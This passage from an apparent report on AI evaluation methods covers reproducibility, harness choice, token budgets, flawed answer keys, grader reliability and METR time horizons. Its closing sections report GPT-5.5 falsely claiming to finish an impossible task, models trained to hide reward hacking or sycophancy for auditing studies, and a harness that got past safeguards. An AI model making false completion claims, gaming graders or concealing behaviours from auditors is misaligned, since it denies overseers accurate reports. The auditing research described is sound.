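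The agreement on GSM8K is encouraging, but the institutes reached it after seeing each other's scores. Teams have more reason to look for mistakes when their results differ from the others', so two laboratories with the same undetected fault would both have stopped looking once their scores matched. The network raised the idea of registering methods before testing. A stronger trial would require every laboratory to submit its score before seeing the others'.

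The second exercise, reported in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), examined whether test results change with the language. The third, which Seah and colleagues describe, moved on to agents and had two parts.

The first part tested whether agents would help with fraud or leak private information, in nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests itself, and the other institutes translated the tasks and judged the results in their own languages. Because one institute ran the main tests, the results show little about differences between test sites, but they show a lot about differences between scorers. Two language models also judged every attempt. One model's verdicts differed from people's in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23–41%. The models were usually more lenient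 than people. Some agents began to carry out a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question. People marked this as a failure, but some of the model judges passed it because the agent had not finished. A suite that fixed everything except the judge could therefore still produce very different scores.

The second part came closer to testing whether sites agree. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran Models E and F on InterCode and Cybench with a common baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same tools. Each institute then changed different settings. In the statistical model the researchers fitted to the results, only temperature had a significant effect, and only for Model E. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference, partly because the agents found ways around a missing tool, such as running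 Python from the command line.

This is useful evidence about settings, but the statistical model had no term for the institute that ran the test. Because each institute varied different settings, a fault at one site could have looked like the effect of a setting. Nobody seems to have published a large trial in which several laboratories run the same code on the same model, submit their scores without seeing the others', and then compare the results by site.

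Two laboratories running identical code can still get different scores, because a host processes requests in groups, and the other requests in a group can slightly change the calculation, even at temperature zero. These small differences may average out over many tasks, but a host that compresses the model or shortens its input can shift the overall score.

### A frozen reference model

Laboratories in other fields check their instruments by measuring a sample that doesn't change. Laboratories that test AI models could do the same with an openly available reference model whose files every site stores and never updates. Each site would run the full suite on it before testing any new model. The 2024 exercise with Llama 3.1 405B worked roughly this way, but it was done only once.

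Suppose three sites each run the reference model five times on the 500 tasks. Their average scores are 75.1%, 74.8% and 71.2%, and single runs at each site typically vary by 0.7 points. An average of five runs should be within about 0.3 points of the site's long-run score. The first two sites agree, but the third site's score is far too low to be chance. Since the model and the tasks are the same everywhere, the problem must be in how that site ran or scored the test.

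The results also give a measure of reproducibility:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the variation between runs at one site and s_L the variation between sites. In the example, s_r is 0.7 points, s_L is about 2.1 and s_R is about 2.3. The difference between two single-run scores from different sites then has a standard error of √2 × 2.3, or 3.2 points, so a three-point lead for one developer's model means very little. If the third site finds its fault and its average rises to 75.0%, the sites no longer differ measurably. The standard error falls to about one point, and the same lead becomes strong evidence of a real difference. With only three sites, these estimates would be rough.

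The third site can't safely correct for the fault by adding 3.8 points to everything it measures, because the fault may affect models differently. A token limit that is too low hardly affects a model that gives up early but can ruin the score of one that reasons at length. Model F reached the limit on about 19% of the Cybench tasks it failed, compared with 81% for Model E, so a site that used only Model F as its reference could easily overlook a problem with the limit. A suite would need several reference models with different habits and abilities. They should also score well below 100%, because a model that solves nearly everything provides little information about the difficult tasks. Whether they have seen the tasks in training matters less, since the sites compare their results only with each other.

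Sites could check their scorers separately, without running the reference model. The organisers would send every site the same saved outputs, including badly formatted answers, refusals and known cases of cheating. If two sites score these outputs differently, the problem is in the scoring. If their scores match on the saved outputs but differ on the reference model's full test, the difference arose while the model was running.

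NAAIMES recommends a simpler check: run a few tasks and see whether the results roughly match the developer's own or other published scores. This can reveal a badly configured model, but it can also lead an evaluator to keep adjusting the test until the result matches the developer's score. This is less of a risk with a frozen model, because no developer is waiting for a good result.

Its main weakness is that it runs on each site's own computers, while many commercial models are available only through the developer's or a cloud company's servers, so it can't detect when a host changes its settings. A developer could help by keeping one older version of a model available, unchanged, for the length of a comparison. Every site would test that version at the start and end, and a shift in every site's results would suggest that the host had changed something.

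## Should every model be tested in the same harness?

A specification can state which harness to use, but evaluators disagree about whether it should be the same one for every model. On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in two different harnesses. A common harness makes models easier to compare, while a harness fitted to one model better shows what that model can do.

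### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions. A model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long record while keeping what matters for the task.

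| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Rough cost, Standard | Rough cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The adapter runs were also cheaper, so the higher scores didn't come from spending more.

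OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

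### The case for a common harness

A model's score in a given harness can be thought of as the sum of three parts:

score = ability of the model + effect of the harness + fit between the two

If two models run in the same harness, any effect the harness has on both scores equally cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. If each model runs in its own developer's harness, the difference may partly reflect how much work each developer put into the harness.

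TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles about Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra appeared to lead by 92 points, but its lead was 55 points when both models used the Standard harness. The other 37 points came from changing the harness for Astra alone. TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison without a warning.

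A harness can also supply abilities that the evaluator didn't mean to test. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra built separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people it tested had no code interpreter.

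Testing models under the same conditions also helps track progress over time. To keep its results comparable, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its short cyber tests and uses a simple harness. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task at which they start to fail.

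The weakness of this argument is that the third part of the sum, the fit between model and harness, doesn't cancel out. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards that reasoning may hurt their performance more than it hurts other models'. A common harness may therefore suit one model much better than another.

Evaluators can check how much the harness affects a comparison by running at least two models in at least two harnesses. If Model A leads Model B by ten points in both, the harness hardly matters. If the lead disappears in one of them, a single score for each model is misleading. The published results for Astra and Sol don't show how much the harness matters on ARC-AGI-3, because Sol's improvement was on the public games and Astra's was on a separate set that ARC Prize doesn't publish in full.

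### The case for a fitted harness

For judging risk, the best harness a capable attacker could build matters more than the average user's. An attacker can try several harnesses and keep whichever works. If the evaluator's harness is worse than the attacker's, a dangerous model may get a reassuring score.

The token budget has a similar effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably complete cyber tasks that take a person about two hours, and with 50 million, tasks that take about 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

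OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, improved performance "by up to 59%". OpenAI doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, but a relative increase seems more likely. On *The Last Ones*, a range with 32 steps, 59 points would be about 19 steps. With 100 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to the news site The Decoder. Opus 4.6 therefore can't have gained 19 steps. Mythos Preview could have done so only if it averaged about three steps with the smaller budget, which seems unlikely for the strongest model in the test.

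If the 59% refers to this range, it is therefore probably a relative gain. For Opus 4.6, that would mean going from about 10 steps to 16. This is still a large improvement, and performance was continuing to rise at the highest budget.

A larger token budget helps more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in one simple harness with unusually high token limits. Raising the limit from a typical 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, though only 12 of its problems were used. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

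Compaction matters most on long tasks, since a short one may never fill the model's context window. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction. Without it, a test may measure how well the model copes with losing earlier context rather than how well it can attack a network.

### Choosing the harness for the claim

OpenAI's playbook resolves much of the dispute by making the harness depend on what the evaluator wants to claim:

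| Claim | Harness | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
| This model can do the task | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | Why the setup is a fair test of the capability, and what it cost |
| Model A is better than Model B | One shared harness, or a small set fixed in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared conditions and their known limitations |
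| These safeguards can withstand attack | A setup built for the strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The safeguards tested, the method of attack and the effort allowed |

A capability score that is still rising at the highest budget should be reported as a lower bound. OpenAI also recommends labelling a comparison as one between systems, rather than models, if each model's harness was optimised separately.

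A harness for testing safeguards may be too weak unless it is fitted to the attack as well as the model. AISI's experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness for attacking GPT-5.5. The harness inserted a pattern that got past the safeguards and kept reusing it as the conversation continued. A test with single prompts could have missed this. But OpenAI warns that an unrealistically large budget can make an attack seem more likely or more serious than it is.

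A comparison of two developers' safeguards would be fairer if the same team had the same time and money to attack each model than if it reused one attack on both. An attack developed on one model and tried unchanged on another may fail only because nobody adapted it to the second model.

The playbook is compatible with the International Network's rule that scoring should always be the same while prompts and settings may vary with the goal, though NAAIMES leaves the problems of testing agents to other documents. It can be hard to separate the scoring from the harness. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers to the same question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the extra submissions added 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. The scorer was the same in both cases, but in the first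 the models could use its results to keep searching.

Scores also depend on which of a model's answers is counted. McFadyen and colleagues normally counted the best one. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. A common scoring rule should therefore also specify which answer counts and what feedback the scorer gives the model.

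OpenAI's own models are among those being tested, so its advice deserves some caution. It suggests the open-source Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents. That would be convenient for OpenAI, which designed Codex to work the way its own models are trained. The retained reasoning and compaction it recommends for ARC-AGI-3 also raised its scores. Its interests are more mixed on dangerous capabilities, because stronger elicitation can produce a score that leads to restrictions on a release. This makes its advice to test those capabilities as hard as possible more convincing.

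### Publishing both scores

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and explains the difference in the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Readers can use the Standard score to compare models and the adapter score to see what Astra can do with OpenAI's own features. But the mistaken comparison with Sol shows how easily people can draw a false conclusion from correct scores quoted outside the leaderboard.

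MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, has long used separate divisions to handle this kind of problem. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that entrants in the Closed division must use the same model as the reference version, so that differences come from the hardware or software. Entrants in the Open division may use a different model or retrain it. Even Closed entrants can write their own version of the software.

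MLPerf's Closed division compares systems by running the same model on each. A closed division for comparing AI models would instead have to run every model in the same harness. An open division could accept any harness that the developer describes in full.

The strict division can attract many entrants even when a freer one is available. In MLPerf's April 2025 round of tests on running trained models, 23 organisations submitted nearly 18,000 results, and most of the activity was in the strict, or "closed", category for data centres, according to AIwire (2025). But hardware companies may be more willing than AI developers to accept common rules, because their customers want to know which machine runs a given model fastest.

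MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* also require anyone who compares two results to clearly identify any difference in division or version in the main text, table or figure. A chart of Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% would have needed such a label. A suite could make developers accept this rule as a condition of entry, though it couldn't force newspapers to follow it.

### A small set of harnesses, or a curve

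Another compromise is to choose a few harnesses in advance and run every model in all of them. One could be minimal, another could use compaction, and a third could let the model run several attempts and choose between them. This reduces the risk that the choice of harness favors one developer's models. According to OpenAI, METR already draws on a small set of reusable harnesses for each batch of time horizons it reports together.

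If the suite reports only each model's best result, chance will push the scores up. Suppose three harnesses are equally good for a model and each score has an independent standard error of two points. The highest of the three will average about 1.7 points above the model's true score. As with prompts, evaluators can avoid this by choosing the harness on separate tuning tasks.

Developers could also supply their own harness, as long as it contained nothing written for the particular tasks. Retained reasoning and compaction would be allowed because OpenAI's customers can use them for any purpose. A maze solver included in the harness would not be allowed, though one that the model wrote during the test might be.

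A third option is to plot the score against the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues did this by recording how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best result. The curve shows whether a model stopped improving or ran out of tokens. It also shows whether the gap between two models depends on the budget, which is important because newer models tend to gain more from large budgets.

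These curves can be fairly inexpensive to produce. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500 per model. Very long tasks would cost more, and AISI is looking for ways to predict performance at high token limits from cheaper runs.

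However, each curve describes only one harness. It may also be slightly wrong at low token limits. A model told it has 50 million tokens might explore at first and succeed late, whereas the same model with a limit of 1 million might try the most likely solution immediately. Evaluators could check for this by running some tasks with the lower limit.

### Equal tokens, equal cost or equal time

Evaluators who want a fair shared budget first have to decide what to make equal. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points in its cyber tests, so this example assumes three invented models that each gain ten points per doubling.

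| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 1 million tokens | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| Price per million tokens | $8 | $1 | $4 |
| Tokens processed per hour | 1 million | 1 million | 8 million |
| **Equal tokens:** 1 million | **50%** | 40% | 35% |
| **Equal cost:** $8 | 50% | **70%** | 45% |
| **Equal time:** one hour | 50% | 40% | **65%** |

Model A wins when every model gets the same number of tokens. Model B wins when each gets $8, because that buys it 8 million tokens, and the three doublings from 1 million add 30 points to its score. Model C wins when each gets an hour, because it is fast enough to gain the same 30 points in that time. The models are the same in all three comparisons, yet each developer could truthfully claim first place on an equal budget.

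Token counts are the best basis for a result that other laboratories have to reproduce, because they don't change with prices or server load. They aren't perfectly comparable across developers, who divide text into tokens differently. Cost is closer to what limits a business or an attacker, but a developer can raise its model's ranking by cutting the price, and an openly available model has no single price. Time matters when someone has to act quickly, such as a defender who needs to repair a flaw before an attacker finds it, but it depends heavily on the hardware.

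A suite could set its limit in tokens and record the cost and time of every run, so that readers can compare models by whichever of the three suits their question. Current reports rarely allow this. McFadyen and colleagues found that, of 61 published sources on the benchmarks in their study, 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no cost limit.

Even with the same number of tokens, a model's score can depend on how it divides them among attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. With the shorter attempts, the average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but by only about three points on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse. The specification therefore has to either fix how evaluators divide the budget or let them use the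 division that suits each model and require them to report it.

For judging risk, the cost per success may be more useful than any fixed budget. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI, proposed calculating this by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. Suppose one model breaks into a simulated network in 50% of attempts at $15 each, and another in 5% of attempts at $1 each. The first costs $30 per success and the second $20, so an attacker who can keep trying without being noticed might prefer the second, despite its lower success rate.

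## What counts as the correct answer when a capability is measured?

Evaluators need a reference to decide whether a model's answer is right. The reference may be a number in a file for a mathematics question, a set of tests for a software repair, or the judgment of a panel of experts or another AI model for an essay. Any of these references can be wrong. Reviews of three well-known benchmarks found errors in one-sixth to two-fifths of the tasks.

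### Answer keys

Experts wrote and checked the mathematics problems in FrontierMath. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and the scorer compares that answer with the key. Every laboratory that runs the comparison should get the same result. But someone must first produce the key, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Of 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

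Suppose the answer key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions. A perfect model would score 90%, and other models would lose about a tenth of their scores, as long as their mistakes rarely match the key's. Two models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% would score about 72% and 63%, so the better one would still lead. This assumes the errors are spread evenly. Errors concentrated in the hardest questions would hide more of the strongest models' advantage.

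The ranking can reverse if a model has memorised the answer key. A model that gives the key's answer to all ten faulty questions and solves 81 of the 90 sound ones scores 91%, beating the perfect model's 90%. A climate model can similarly score well by repeating ERA5's rainfall errors.

### Program tests

Tests of a software repair can accept many different solutions, unlike a single stored answer, but they can also be too strict or too lenient. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that 35.5% had tests that required one particular way of writing the repair. Another 18.8% had tests for things that weren't in the task description. In one of these, a programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematics function at once. The task described only one fault, but the tests checked all three, so models often made the requested repair and still failed.

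These flaws and a few other problems affect 82 tasks, the 59.4% mentioned earlier. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and any task with impossible tests was certain to be among them. The audit found flaws in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, whereas applying the 59.4% to all 500 would give 297.

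The true total may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Since o3 consistently passed the tests for those tasks, the tests can't reject every correct repair, but they could accept incomplete ones. Auditing only the tasks that a model fails is a poor way to find lenient tests.

If the 82 flawed tasks can't be solved without prior knowledge, the highest score a model could reach without it would be 83.6%, not much above the best model's 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly request, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

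OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed that 200 of these were broken, while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, confirmed 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its index of coding agents in mid-June.

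| Benchmark | Tasks in the set | Tasks with errors | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | At least 82 | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 200 to 249 | 27.4% to 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147 | 42% |

Broken tasks don't always lower a score. The best models scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which means they passed 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the model passed all 69, at least 36 of its passes came from tasks with a different main fault, perhaps because it guessed or remembered a requirement missing from the task. We therefore can't tell from the audit how much higher or lower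 the model would score on a repaired benchmark.

### Experts and AI graders

When no answer key or test can check a piece of work, evaluators ask experts to judge it. Experts also miss flaws. Three software engineers reviewed each SWE-bench Verified task before the benchmark's release, but a later review, with at least six engineers per task, found 82 flawed tasks.

Experts are also expensive, and they may apply different standards. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers judged none of the designs useful. Another laboratory's researchers might be less strict, so a suite would need a common marking scheme and some answers that every panel of experts marks.

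An AI grader can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but evaluators first have to compare its marks with those of experts. The percentage of answers on which they agree can be misleading. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

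It is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.

A high kappa doesn't guarantee that the grader ranks models correctly. Suppose experts pass 60% of Model A's answers and 55% of Model B's. An AI grader accepts 95% of the good answers from each model, but it accepts 10% of A's bad answers and 30% of B's, because B's mistakes sound more convincing. The grader therefore passes 61% of A's answers and about 66% of B's, and ranks B above A.

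| | Passed by experts | Passed by AI grader | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 61% | 93% |
| Model B | 55% | 66% | 84% |

With equal numbers of answers from each model, the grader's overall agreement is 88% and its kappa is 0.76, but it still ranks the weaker model ahead. A suite should therefore report how often the grader rejects good answers and how often it accepts bad ones, separately for each model it tests.

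In the recent SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers' labels for what was wrong with a task overlapped with those from the agent review in 74% of cases. OpenAI doesn't correct this figure for chance, and the engineers could choose several labels, which made an overlap more likely. They could also read the automated analysis after forming their own view, and a researcher made the final decision in the agent review. The 74% therefore probably overstates how well agents alone would agree with engineers who never saw their work.

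The agent review found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did. In the joint exercise by government institutes, AI judges were usually more lenient than people. METR's tests give another reason for caution, because models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

### Human time as a measuring scale

Evaluators can also measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

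METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the organisation pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people need 2, 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 16, or about 5 hours. The ordinary average would be 7.3 hours, because the slowest time affects it more.

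The curve that METR fits to each model's results can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of four hours and b = 1 has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task.

Measured human times are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from under 3 hours to over 12. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

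*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update in November. Newsroom America reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite. Strong models can still fail the longer tasks, but replacing the estimated times with measurements is more expensive for these tasks.

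Even a measured time is uncertain when only a few people have tried the task, but METR's analysis treats the times as exact. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including this uncertainty widened the horizons' margins of error by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of the mean, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.5's anywhere from about 2.3 to 12.3 hours.

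These errors matter much less for comparing models than for describing what a model can do. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles, but the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. ErnestScribbler likewise found that the rate at which horizons double over time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Errors that grow or shrink with task length do distort the comparison. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to its best people. The times for those tasks would then be too short, and so would the horizons of the strongest models. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

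Equal increases in human time don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models barely changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

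Tasks that take people about the same time can also differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

People also fail at long tasks, so a fixed 50% success threshold is a questionable standard. If people complete 40% of a set of 16-hour tasks and a model completes 45%, the model has outperformed them without reaching a 16-hour horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models' success rates with people's. METR has downplayed human success rates because its testers had little incentive to finish long tasks, so a model might beat them mainly by not giving up.

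### When models outperform the experts

If a model is better than the people who wrote the answer key, some of its correct answers will count as mistakes. Evaluators then need a reference that doesn't depend on an expert solving the problem first.

For mathematics, the correct answer can be a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a program checks every step. The model can't pass by guessing, and the evaluator doesn't have to understand the proof. But someone still has to translate the problem into the formal language correctly. Suppose a problem asks for three positive whole numbers that satisfy x³ + 2y³ = 4z³, and the translation omits the word "positive". A model could answer with three zeros, and Lean would accept the proof even though it doesn't solve the original problem.

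Epoch AI has turned open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős into a benchmark. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Seventeen of the problems now have solutions, including any that people found without AI, and Epoch links to any published Lean proofs. The problems had no known answers when the benchmark began, so there was no answer key that could contain errors. However, a problem that no model can solve doesn't help distinguish between models, and a published solution may end up in the next model's training data.

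Outside mathematics, evaluators can look for tasks that, like factoring, are easier to check than to solve. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are right. An evaluator can run an exploit to see whether it breaks into a test computer. An evaluator can also rank two models on a delivery-scheduling task by comparing the costs of their schedules, without knowing the best possible one, provided that both schedules keep to the rules.

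Such tasks may be unrepresentative because they are easy to check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work. METR found evidence for this in its own tests, where agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

The remaining option is to see how a model's work turns out in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

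These rates look low beside METR's results. In January, METR estimated that GPT-5, a much older model, would succeed half the time on tasks of about three and a half hours. Naam sees such gaps as evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. He is probably right in part, but the two sets of results may also measure task length differently. METR's testers start a task with little background, so an experienced employee who knows the project could finish the same work faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for such employees, its three-hour tasks could take METR's testers a whole day.

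Real-world results are hard to use in a shared suite because each company has different tasks, software and staff, and a project may have failed for reasons unrelated to the model. These results are better suited to checking whether the suite's scores predict anything useful.

### What a certified test item would need

Chemists have a stricter kind of reference than any of these. A certified reference material is a sample, such as a bottle of water containing a little lead, with a certificate that gives the amount of lead, the uncertainty of that value and its link to recognised units of measurement. The producer also checks that all the bottles are alike and sets an expiry date. If the certified value is 10.0 ± 0.2 micrograms per litre and a laboratory measures 11.0 ± 0.3, the gap is nearly three times the combined uncertainty of 0.36, so the laboratory should look for a fault.

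A frozen reference model, as described earlier, can show that laboratories agree with one another. Certified test items could also show whether the results they agree on are right. An equivalent certificate might contain the following:

| Reference material | Test item |
|---|---|
| Certified value | The answer or tests, and how the producer established them |
| Uncertainty | The chance that the key is wrong, and a range for the human time |
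| Identical samples | Evidence that different versions of the item are equally hard |
| Expiry date | A date for rechecking whether the answer has leaked or the software has changed |
| Intended use | The skill the item measures, and the tools it allows |

Two independent reviews could provide an estimate of how often the answer key is wrong. Suppose one team finds 20 errors in the key to a 500-item test, another finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. The second team caught half of the errors the first team found, so it probably caught about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 50. Together the teams found 35, so about 15 remain after those are fixed. A model that answers every item correctly should then score about 97%, and a one-point lead near the top of the scale could easily be due to errors in the key. More than 15 errors will remain if both teams tended to overlook the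 same ones.

A certified human time would be much more expensive. For the task that three people completed in 2, 4 and 16 hours, the 95% interval for the typical time runs from about 20 minutes to 70 hours, assuming the logarithms of such times form a bell curve, as is usual. Narrowing it to within a factor of 1.5 either way would take about 30 people, or 1,200 hours of skilled work for a 40-hour task. A suite's builders could probably afford this for only a few tasks, and would have to estimate the difficulty of the others from how models and smaller groups of people perform on them.

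## What can a safety test be checked against?

Evaluators can design a safety test so that they know for certain what the model did in it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished the task, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Because the task was impossible, all of those claims were false. But customers rarely give a coding assistant an impossible task, and nobody can look up how often GPT-5.5 makes false claims about ordinary ones, so evaluators have no independent figure to compare the 29% with.

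Most tests of propensities and safeguards lack a reference to check them against. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators doesn't try to settle how to test propensities. Evaluators have some partial substitutes for a reference: models with a planted fault, a reference system, controlled studies with people, and records of real use.

### Models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can train a model to have a known fault and see whether a test detects it, much as the perfect-model experiment gives climate scientists a simulated future to check against. If they also run the test on models without the fault, they can count its false alarms as well as its hits.

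*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of this idea. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective: getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how its work was graded. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 19% to 99%. The teams also couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

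Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time, and built 56 models for it to investigate. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then applied one of two kinds of further training to make the model less likely to admit it. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models, each of which showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

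The agent questions a model and finishes with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI model judges whether any guess is right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each set of tools. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of them. The best tool, which had a second model write many opening passages for the model under investigation to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

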